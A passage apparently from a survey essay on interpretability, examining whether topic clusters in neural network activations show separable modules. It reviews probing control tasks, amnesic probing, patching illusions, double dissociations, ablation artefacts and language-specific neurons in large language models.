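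A similar gap appears in more recent work in other settings. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 ordinary digit classifiers and 20 with an extra penalty that pulled neurons into groups specialising in different digits. Both types were about 98.5% accurate, and standard measures of how they represented similarities between images hardly differed. Representational similarity analysis, for example, averaged 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the clustered ones.

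The organisation of the neurons changed a great deal. A score comparing how the neurons were arranged by their responses fell from 0.958 to 0.502. According to a gradient-based estimate, the clustered networks also relied on neurons more specific to each digit. Their accuracy on heavily blurred images was 28% rather than 32%. So networks can produce their answers differently in ways that tables of similarities between inputs don't show. But Bertram and colleagues did not ablate the groups, so they do not claim to have found causally separate parts.

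The distinction between upstream and downstream also applies to sparse-autoencoder features in language models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a model's weights to calculate which input tokens activate a feature and which output tokens the feature makes more likely. Some features may match no recognisable input or output tokens because they influence which tokens the model attends to, so labelling them by the topic of the texts that activate them would miss what they do.

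### Comparing whole transformers

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues asked whether transformers with similar representations make similar predictions (*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, 2023). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The vectors that the second layer's attention uses for this search encode how deeply the brackets are nested, so one might expect models with similar vectors to behave similarly.

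The experiment used three models at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 dimensions. Wider models had more similar attention vectors across training runs. But on sequences that differed from the training data, including more deeply nested ones, wider models agreed less often in their predictions. For deeper nesting, the similarity of the second feed-forward network's outputs matched the pattern of agreement better, so the attention vectors may have been the wrong ones to compare. The experiment was small, and other similarity measures gave different patterns.

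A direct test with ablation supports the same caution. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, every similarity measure tested was more sensitive to ablation's effect on what a linear classifier could read than to its effect on the network's own performance.

### Could training make the two coincide?

One objection to the toy networks is that nobody trained them. Training makes some sets of weights that solve a task more likely than others. It often includes a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent may favor certain solutions even without one. These biases might remove useless topic neurons and align the remaining clusters with separate computations.

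The doubling network shows how this could happen. If each output weight has a small random error with variance v, the expected squared error is v times the sum of the squared activations, or v × (9 + 1) = 10v. Without the topic neurons, it would be only v, so pressure to withstand such errors would favour removing those neurons. Braun and colleagues found a similar effect in their ReLU networks, where adding neurons with zero output weights made performance more sensitive to noise in the weights. Their digit classifier, trained from small initial weights, also had similarities that reflected the task, but they attribute this kind of alignment to an inductive bias and warn against assuming it without justification.

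But training can favor keeping topic neurons if they are useful. Suppose the doubling network must also name the topic in a second output. It then needs the topic information, but the operand neuron can still double x for both topics. Ablating the topic-A neuron would harm the naming of topic A but not the doubling, so a researcher who combined the scores for the two tasks could mistake this for damage to topic A's arithmetic. Similarly, information that a passage is about biology helps a language model predict words such as "enzyme", whether or not the model uses separate components to reason about biology.

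Experiments on trained networks show no general tendency for the two kinds of modularity to coincide. Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream groupings still differed after training. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, the choice between softplus and tanh determined whether groups of selective neurons were also separable parts. Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks trained on artificial data had more similar representations. This suggests that size can make solutions more consistent, but two networks can share the same clusters and still lack separate parts. To find out whether clusters and modules coincide in a particular language model, researchers therefore have to apply probes and ablations to the same domains.

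## The inference from topic clusters to modules, premise by premise

Someone who finds that a model's activations cluster by topic, and concludes that the model has a module for each topic, relies on five premises:

1. The clusters come from the network's processing and not just from surface features of the text.
2. The network uses the topic information.
3. Different parts of the network do the work for different topics.
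4. The ablation results that show this are not artefacts.
5. Researchers can replace one part while the rest of the network stays fixed.

If one of these premises fails, the network may still have modules, but the clusters are not good evidence for them. The rotated network, for example, has a replaceable part for each topic but no clusters.

### Processing or surface features

A probe may distinguish biology questions from history questions because they use different words, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure the second effect. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then created what they call a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random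 tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its high accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6% but hardly changed its score on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores "selectivity", which is unrelated to a neuron's preference for a domain.

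The control task also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the accuracy gap between real and random tags was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer may have scored higher only because its vectors make individual words easier to identify. A topic probe could score higher on an early layer for the same reason.

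Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word's random tag never depends on context, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so it imitates a language task poorly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A small gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is a good reason for caution, but it does not show which probe is best.

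Topics belong to whole questions, so a topic probe needs a different control task. A researcher could assign each word a random topic, then label each question with the most common topic among its words. If a probe predicts these meaningless labels for new questions almost as well as it predicts the real topics, it can probably learn a "topic" from any set of word associations.

To test whether the model's activations carry information about topic beyond vocabulary, a researcher can train a classifier on word counts alone. If it gets 83% of topics right and the probe gets 85%, the activations add very little. Questions with misleading vocabulary are more informative. A history question about when Robert Hooke first described cells shares words with biology questions, so a probe that classifies it as history has probably picked up more than vocabulary.

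An untrained copy of the network is another useful baseline. Even with random weights, it gives different words different vectors, so a probe may read topics from it quite well. Only the improvement over this copy can come from training. Researchers can also use a weak trained model such as GPT-2 as a baseline. If that model has the same clusters but cannot answer the questions, the clusters are poor evidence of a mechanism for answering them.

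If a cluster remains after these comparisons, training has made the topic easier to decode than it would be from the words alone, but later layers may not use this information.

### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted a property from a model's vectors to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe to read the property and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and checked its predictions.

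They applied the method just before the final prediction step of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. With every word visible in the input, BERT identified about 94% correctly. The table shows the effects of removing four properties, and of removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy with random directions removed |
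|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing, which would have been right 59% of the time, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removing a property would cause.

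The comparison with random directions is essential. For a sixth property, the grammatical relations between words, the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and word accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so almost all of the loss would have occurred whichever directions the researchers had removed.

Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained only the final step. With detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 93%, so the missing labels could account for the damage. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 74%, so the method had probably removed other useful information.

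A model may also use a topic for one kind of prediction and not for another. When the words BERT had to predict were visible, removing information about where phrases end caused no loss of accuracy. When the researchers hid those words, the same removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

To apply the method to biology, a researcher would remove the directions that distinguish biology from other subjects and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. If biology answers get much worse in the first case than in the second, the model uses something at that layer that correlates with the topic. The test can miss information that only a nonlinear classifier can read, as in the rotated network. It also doesn't show that biology has its own mechanism, because a shared mechanism could use the topic as an input.

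### The dormant pathway

An intervention on a subspace can change the output even if the network never uses that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden neurons and outputs its input x. The first and third neurons copy x, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron disconnected, because it has no effect on the output, and the second dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies.

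Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from a run on x = 3, but only along the direction that adds the first two neurons. The patch changes their sum from 1 to 3 and leaves their difference at 1.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 1, patched from x = 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

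The patched network gives the answer for x = 3 because the patch uses the variation in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one. The patch does not touch the third neuron, which carries x to the output. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude from the answer that they had found where the network stores x.

Ablation can go wrong in the same way. If x is either 1 or −1, setting this direction to its average makes the second neuron −x/2. The output becomes −x + x = 0, so the network seems to have lost the information it needs. A probe is less likely than a search for whatever changes the output to choose such a direction, because a neuron that never varies can't help the probe predict x. Amnesic probing is therefore less prone to this problem, though real neurons are rarely perfectly constant.

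Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and John hands something to someone. The correct name is "Mary", which has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes very little to this task, but an automatic search found a direction among its neurons that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the whole feed-forward network slightly increased it.

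To expose the illusion, they split the direction into a connected part, which could affect the feed-forward network's output, and a disconnected part, which could not. Patching along only the connected part reduced the preference by 13.5%, so most of the original effect had depended on the disconnected part. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7% before they removed the disconnected part and by 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

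This illusion can arise in many ways in a feed-forward layer. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, but their output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues admit that in their toy network the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of axes, so a rotation of the hidden layer could make the suspicious direction look like the real one. In GPT-2, a similar relabelling would be a less natural description because it would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

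### Different parts for different topics

The next premise is that a network that uses topic information handles different topics with different parts. The standard evidence for this is a double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues write shows that two functions "rely on separable neural machinery, not merely that they activate different populations." A well-known experiment from the 1990s shows why "separable machinery" need not mean a module for each function.

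In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut examined a network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning. Of the two patients with brain damage who provided the background, one could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. The traditional explanation would be that the brain has separate components for the two kinds of word.

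Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the network as having 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of 10 units between them. Further groups of 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning and sound units, so that the network settled into a complete pattern over several steps. The network learned 40 words. Each concrete word had more features of meaning than an abstract word, but all words passed through the same layers.

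Plaut's network mainly lost the ability to read abstract words when he removed connections from the letters to the first hidden layer, and mainly concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this to concrete words having more features, which let them make better use of the feedback connections. Abstract words, with fewer features, depended more on the signal from the letters. The two sites therefore did different jobs, but neither job was specific to reading abstract or concrete words.

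Inferring a topic module in a language model could be the same kind of mistake. Suppose ablating one group of neurons harms physics and ablating another harms history. The first group might handle numbers and the second names, which both subjects need to different degrees. A researcher can test this with physics questions that contain no numbers and history questions that are full of dates. If ablating the first group harms the history questions but not the physics questions, the group is not specific to physics. The equivalent test in Plaut's network would use concrete words with few features and abstract words with many.

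### Replies to Plaut

Bullinaria doesn't dispute Plaut's result. He argues that the two sites clearly contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and that the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the sites modules. Under the definition used here, that depends on what the module is supposed to do. The damage gives some evidence that letter processing and clean-up are separate computations, but naming them after the words they affect most would be misleading.

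His more general objection is to the size of such networks. In a small network, a single neuron may contribute so much to an output that it acts as a module by itself, and random damage can then produce dissociations in any direction. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden neurons on the same task. In the smaller networks, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total, because positive and negative contributions cancelled, but few were in the larger ones. He concludes that researchers may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of neurons to avoid these artefacts.

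Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler design. Their network had no hidden layer. It connected letters directly to features of meaning, which were also connected to one another. They trained 10 networks on 80 words, made 10 copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the feedback connections between features mainly harmed concrete words. Damage to the connections from the letters usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words.

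Malharin and colleagues count this second result as a double dissociation from damage to a single pathway, because neuropsychologists have traditionally needed only one patient with each pattern of impairment. That is a low standard for a network that researchers can damage hundreds of times. If performance on two kinds of word varies at random, some damaged copies will do worse on one kind and some on the other. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this argument about another network with a single mechanism, in which the apparent dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the chosen ablation's effect falls outside the distribution of effects from many random ablations.

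A single shared resource can also produce a misleading pattern if the amount of damage varies. Suppose task 1 declines steadily as neurons disappear, while task 2 holds up at first and then collapses:

| Neurons removed from one shared pool | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 30% | 5% |

The lightly damaged network performs better on task 2 than on task 1, and the heavily damaged network does the reverse. But the heavier damage reduced performance on both tasks, so these results are no evidence that the tasks rely on separate parts. Saha and colleagues' index would be zero, because the largest collateral loss, 70 points on task 1, exceeds the smallest intended loss, 30 points on the same task.

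Chater concludes more broadly that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot "reliably serve to uncover cognitive structure". He would judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. Recent work on artificial networks can supply some of that evidence. For instance, Saha and colleagues also tested their method on pairs of tasks that share a computation, and it correctly failed to separate them.

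Showing that two abilities are separable in a trained network also doesn't show how they developed. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that finding separate circuits for language in a language model would not show that the model's ability to diagnose patients is independent of language. Language may have shaped that ability during training, even if researchers can now damage the two separately. A double dissociation between two topics therefore supports a claim only about the trained network.

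### Later layers can hide the damage

Ablation results are hard to interpret because removing one part of a network changes what the other parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's original answer than before. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

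If an ablated layer had added 10 points to the right answer's score, the final score would thus fall by only about 3. A researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the layer's usual contribution. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks learn to compensate for missing parts because of dropout, which switches off random parts during training. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They speculate that training may sometimes damage parts of a network by accident and so reward the ability to compensate.

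Compensation can also make a shared part look specialised. Suppose a group of neurons adds 10 points to the right answer's score on both biology and history questions. If later layers restore 8 of those points on history and none on biology, ablating the group lowers the score by 10 points on biology and 2 on history. The group then looks specialised for biology, although it contributed equally to both subjects. McGrath and colleagues did not test for this, but their results suggest it could happen, so anyone interpreting a damage matrix should consider it.

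As a precaution, researchers can measure a part's direct effect as well as its total effect. Millière and Buckner describe a common philosophical definition on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while everything else stays fixed. An ordinary ablation lets all the later layers change, so it measures the total effect. To isolate the direct effect, McGrath and colleagues calculated how much a layer's own output adds to the final score. But this measure misses effects that pass through later layers, and early layers work mainly through later ones, so they have almost no direct effect. If the two measures give different results for which topics depend on a part, researchers can ablate it together with the layers that seem to compensate for it.

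### Unnatural values and lucky choices

What an ablation removes depends on the value that replaces the activation. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on biology questions and 1 on questions about each of three other subjects, with slight variation between questions. Setting it to 0 gives it a value it may never normally take. Setting it to 1.5, its average over all four subjects, removes the signal that a question is about biology. Setting it to 3 on biology questions keeps that signal and removes only the variation among those questions.

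Comparing the last two ablations can help show whether the neurons only label the topic or also process its content. If replacing their activations with their overall average makes biology answers worse, but replacing them with their average on biology questions does not, the network probably needs from these neurons only the information that the question is about biology. If both replacements make the answers worse, the neurons also carry details that vary between biology questions.

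A third option is to replace each neuron's activation with its activation on another input, which is a value the neuron really takes. McGrath and colleagues did this with activations from 15 other prompts for each ablation. The effects varied widely between replacements, so a single replacement would have been unreliable. In Bullinaria's simulations, the relative losses on different kinds of item depended on whether the damage removed neurons or connections. A claim about modules is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of ablation.

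Choosing and testing neurons on the same questions can also produce false results. Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 groups of neurons, none specific to biology, and chance shifts each group's measured loss on biology by about 4 points. The group with the largest loss will seem to cause around 13 points of extra damage. If the researcher picks that group and reports its loss on the same questions, the group will look specialized for biology. On new questions, the extra damage should disappear.

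As well as new questions, the researcher needs random groups of neurons for comparison. These should be the same size as the chosen group, come from the same layers and have similar average activity, because silencing a very active neuron usually changes more than silencing a quiet one. Any optimisation must also be equal for the chosen and random groups. In Wang and Veitch's 2025 experiment, the chosen attention heads lost much of their apparent advantage once random heads were edited just as carefully.

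If the double dissociation holds up across these checks, the parts are causally separable, at least for the domains tested.

### Replacing the part

Even a perfect ablation result doesn't show whether the rest of the network would work with a different version of the part. The two sign-flip networks have separable parts, but these fail when swapped between the networks. Establishing the last premise requires a test that replaces the part while keeping all the other weights frozen.

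A replacement can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit like those ROME makes. Such an edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. They propose that this explains Hase and colleagues' finding that the traced location of a fact does not predict where editing will work. This is one reason to begin a replacement test by removing the old part and checking that the ability declines.

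Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Roland and colleagues (2026) trained models to have removable parts, and those models come closest to passing such a test. Topic clusters in an ordinary model are no reason to expect it to come as close, because its training reserved no weights for any topic.

### The five steps in a table

The table applies to any claim that a network has a module for a topic. A study that reports only probe accuracy provides evidence for the first row at most.

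| Premise | Main objection | Test | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster comes from the network's processing | Vocabulary, style or a powerful probe could explain it | Control tasks, matched vocabulary, untrained and weak models | Training made the topic easier to read |
| The network uses the information | Networks carry information they ignore, and an intervention can switch on a dormant pathway | Remove the topic's directions, compare with random directions, and check that the effect survives without the disconnected part | Behaviour depends on something that goes along with the topic |
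| Different parts do the work for different topics | Topics can depend to different degrees on parts with other jobs | Double dissociation, repeated with questions that separate the topic from features such as numbers or length | Each topic relies on something the other can do without |
| The ablation result is not an artefact | Later layers compensate, replacement values are unnatural, or chance guided the choice of neurons | Several kinds of ablation, direct and total effects, new questions, matched random groups | The parts are causally separable |
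| Researchers can replace one part alone | The other parts may depend on its particular conventions | Remove, retrain and swap the part with all other weights frozen | Functional modularity, for the domains and replacements tested |

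## Academic subjects and languages: what can be decoded and what can be removed

Armstrong and colleagues ran the same tests on academic subjects and on languages, including computer code. Their probe could identify the subject of a question, but removing the neurons that responded most to one subject also harmed performance on the others. Removing the neurons that responded most to one language ruined performance in that language but, on average, barely affected the others.

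### One procedure for both kinds of domain

The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which together have 939,008 feed-forward neurons. The subject questions fell into four groups: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The language and code samples were English Wikipedia articles, Python programming problems, and Spanish and Chinese text from a collection of translations.

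For each domain, they held the 2% of neurons with the highest domain share (9,175 neurons in Mistral) at zero on every token. They then measured the damage in all four domains and subtracted the damage from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

Damage to a subject was measured as the drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and damage to a language as the rise in the model's average next-token loss. The loss on one token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss rises by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

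| Result across the three models | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a domain share above 0.60 | None | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the targeted domain | 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 3.1 to 7.6 percentage points | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

A rise of 1.82 nats means the probability of the right token typically falls to about a sixth of what it was, and a rise of 3.37 nats means it falls to about one twenty-ninth. Zeroing Mistral's Chinese neurons had the largest effect, adding 8.58 nats on Chinese text and 0.013 nats on English. Zeroing just 2,293 of them, or 0.5% of the model's neurons, added 6.09 nats on Chinese.

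The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, while the English and code neurons were spread more evenly. Because the final layers are closest to the output, many of the Chinese neurons may help produce Chinese characters rather than interpret Chinese sentences.

The 0.60 threshold was not used to choose which neurons to remove. The four language sets together contain almost 8% of a model's neurons, but at most 1.14% of neurons pass the threshold, so at least 85% of the ablated neurons fell below it. The absence of subject neurons above 0.60 therefore doesn't rule out separable sets of subject neurons, which the ablations test for.

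Armstrong and colleagues also report that the sets hardly overlap, but this is weak evidence of separate functions. Any two language sets shared less than 0.3% of their combined neurons, and most pairs of subject sets shared less than 0.2%. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so a very high share for one domain leaves little for the others. Selecting neurons by share therefore tends to produce sets with little overlap, whatever the neurons do.

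### "Code" neurons and mathematics

The researchers then gave the models 150 school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the percentage that each model solved.

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
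| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Zeroing the code neurons lowered performance by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing the random set did. The problems contain no code, so "code neurons" describes what activates these neurons but not everything they do. They might handle numbers, symbols or step-by-step procedures, which both programs and mathematical solutions need. Telling these possibilities apart would take further tests, such as arithmetic without a story and logic puzzles without numbers.

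A difference between two scores of around 30% on 150 problems has a standard error of about 5 points if the runs are independent. The effect of the code neurons is much larger than that, but most of the other differences are not. In Qwen, even the random ablation appeared to improve the score by 5.3 points. Comparing the Qwen results with this higher score makes the loss larger (17.3 points, versus 12.0 against the intact model), although Armstrong and colleagues say it makes their results conservative.

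The models also had to write out a complete solution, in which one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The experiment had no comparison task that required an equally long answer without mathematics, so it can't rule out that removing the code neurons harms long chains of reasoning in general.

### The subject matrix is not flat

The damage matrices for subjects have a weak diagonal on average, although Armstrong and colleagues describe them as flat. The targeted subject lost 12 to 18 points more than it did under random ablation, while the other subjects lost 3 to 8 points more.

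The paper reports that the ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal damage is at most 2.4 in every model, but its own ranges contradict this. In one model, off-diagonal damage averaged 3.1 points. Diagonal damage averaged at least 12.1 points in every model, so the ratio in that one must be at least 3.9.

Part of the diagonal effect may come from the elementary-science row. Zeroing the elementary-science neurons lowered performance in every subject, which the researchers attribute to general vocabulary and common sense that the other subjects also use. They describe the entries in the other three rows as similar on and off the diagonal. The averages suggest that the selected neurons matter somewhat more for their own subject, but alone they do not show whether any one subject is separable.

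The results for subjects and languages are also hard to compare directly, because the two tests measure damage differently. Accuracy on the four-option subject questions seldom falls far below 25%, the level of guessing, whereas the loss on text in a language can rise without limit. An ablation could also make the right answer much less likely but still leave it the most likely option, in which case accuracy would not change. For a more direct comparison, researchers could measure the loss on biology and physics textbooks and the accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Spanish and Chinese.

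For languages, the paper reports diagonal damage up to 595 times the off-diagonal damage. The ratio is this large because the off-diagonal damage is close to zero. In Mistral, the averages are 3.37 and 0.006 nats, a ratio of about 560. An off-diagonal average of 0.012 nats would still be negligible, but it would halve the ratio. In the other two models, the off-diagonal average is negative, meaning that removing the language neurons harmed other domains less than removing random neurons did, so the ratio has no clear meaning.

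The comparison with random neurons used only one random set for each number of neurons, drawn from all layers, whereas the Spanish and Chinese sets were concentrated in the final layers. This difference in position is unlikely to explain the language results, because a set that was harmful only because of its position should have damaged the other languages too. For subjects, the differences are only a few points, so a different random set might have changed the conclusion.

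A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose neurons only by how active they were. This method would miss a neuron that is equally active on biology and physics but matters much more for biology. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on gradients or relevance might find other neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, for example, selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and reports separable sets for broad kinds of reasoning. The subject experiment also didn't try removing subspaces. Its result is therefore evidence against sets of highly active, subject-specific neurons, but not against separable subjects in general.

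### Does the training data explain the difference?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that specialised sets of neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level." Chinese and English texts share few tokens, so training on Chinese would mostly adjust weights useful for Chinese and leave those for English alone. Over billions of tokens, this would produce separate neurons. But biology and physics texts share most of their English vocabulary, so training on either would adjust many of the same weights.

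The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training models on different data. They compared three finished models whose training data they had not examined. As evidence, they point out that zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score on the mathematics problems by 10.0 points and Qwen's by 1.3, and did not lower Mistral's. They say this matches how much Chinese-language mathematics each model was presumably trained on. But Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and was presumably trained on more of it than Llama was, so their explanation would predict a larger effect in Qwen.

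They also report that damage to the targeted language increased with model size, from 1.82 nats in the smallest model to 3.37 in the largest. Since a different company built the model at each size, the increase could equally reflect differences in data or design.

To test the explanation directly, researchers could replace each distinct word in the biology texts with its own new token, used nowhere else, before training. This would change the tokens but keep the content. The explanation would have strong support if the trained model had separable biology neurons and an otherwise identical model trained on the original texts did not.

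In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to the input of already trained models, rewriting Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet. They then looked for language-specific neurons in both versions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Hindi neurons for the two scripts were largely different, although the sentences were the same. The neurons for romanised text hardly overlapped with the English ones either. Larger models showed the same separation, even though they could translate romanised text fairly well.

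Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the neurons for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 70%. "Hindi neurons" may therefore be mainly neurons for Devanagari, Hindi's usual script. This is consistent with specialisation following tokens, but it does not show that the training data caused that specialisation.

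The claim that parts are separable only where tokens are separate is too strong, although it may hold under ordinary training. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English Wikipedia and controlled which weights the biology articles could update, which produced a biology part that could be removed.

### Finding language neurons by how often they are active

The search for language neurons began before this comparison. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It ignores how large a neuron's activation is and counts how often it is above zero. If pₖ is the fraction of tokens in language k on which this happens, the method divides each pₖ by the sum over all languages to get qₖ and calculates

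LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₗ ln qₗ)

With seven languages, a neuron's entropy ranges from 0, if it is active in only one language, to ln 7 (about 1.95), if it is active equally often in all of them. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that were not often active in any language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that the result depends heavily on these cut-offs.

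Zeroing the neurons for one language in Llama 2 made the model worse at predicting text, mainly in that language. Selecting neurons by average activation, which is closer to the domain share, caused more interference between languages. For example, zeroing the Indonesian set also damaged performance in Spanish.

In the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the method found 836 neurons for English and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Most were in the earliest and latest layers. The researchers also had GPT-4 score the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The languages were less cleanly separated on this measure. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but also lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, possibly because the two languages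 share characters.

Activating language neurons can also change which language a model uses. The same model answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the rate rose to 99%.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, extended this to 18 languages, using neurons that LAPE selected. With the best settings, amplifying these neurons moved the model towards an answer in the intended language more than 90% of the time on average. Their measure counts even small shifts towards that language, so the model did not necessarily answer in it.

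Amplifying another language's neurons usually made the models worse at the task. On one test of common-sense reasoning, it lowered average accuracy by 3 to 7 points, whereas amplifying the neurons for the test's own language changed accuracy by about 1 point at most. So amplifying these neurons can switch a model between languages, but it doesn't make one language's neurons a working substitute for another's.

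### Finding language neurons by relevance

A neuron can be active mostly in one language without being necessary for that language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore selects neurons by their contribution to the output. The method takes the score that the model gives its output and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. Each neuron's share is its relevance score for that input.

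They then look at how a neuron's relevance R varies across many inputs in one language, using a statistic called kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of R and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a neuron is highly relevant to a few inputs and barely relevant to the rest. The method selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. These neurons are only candidates, so the researchers zero them to test whether the model depends on them for the target language.

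They summarise the damage in a score called LangSpec-F1. If D is the accuracy lost in the target language, then

precision = D / (D + largest loss in another language)

recall = D / original accuracy in the target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows some of their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each language has a different multiple-choice test, and accuracy is given in percent.

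| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
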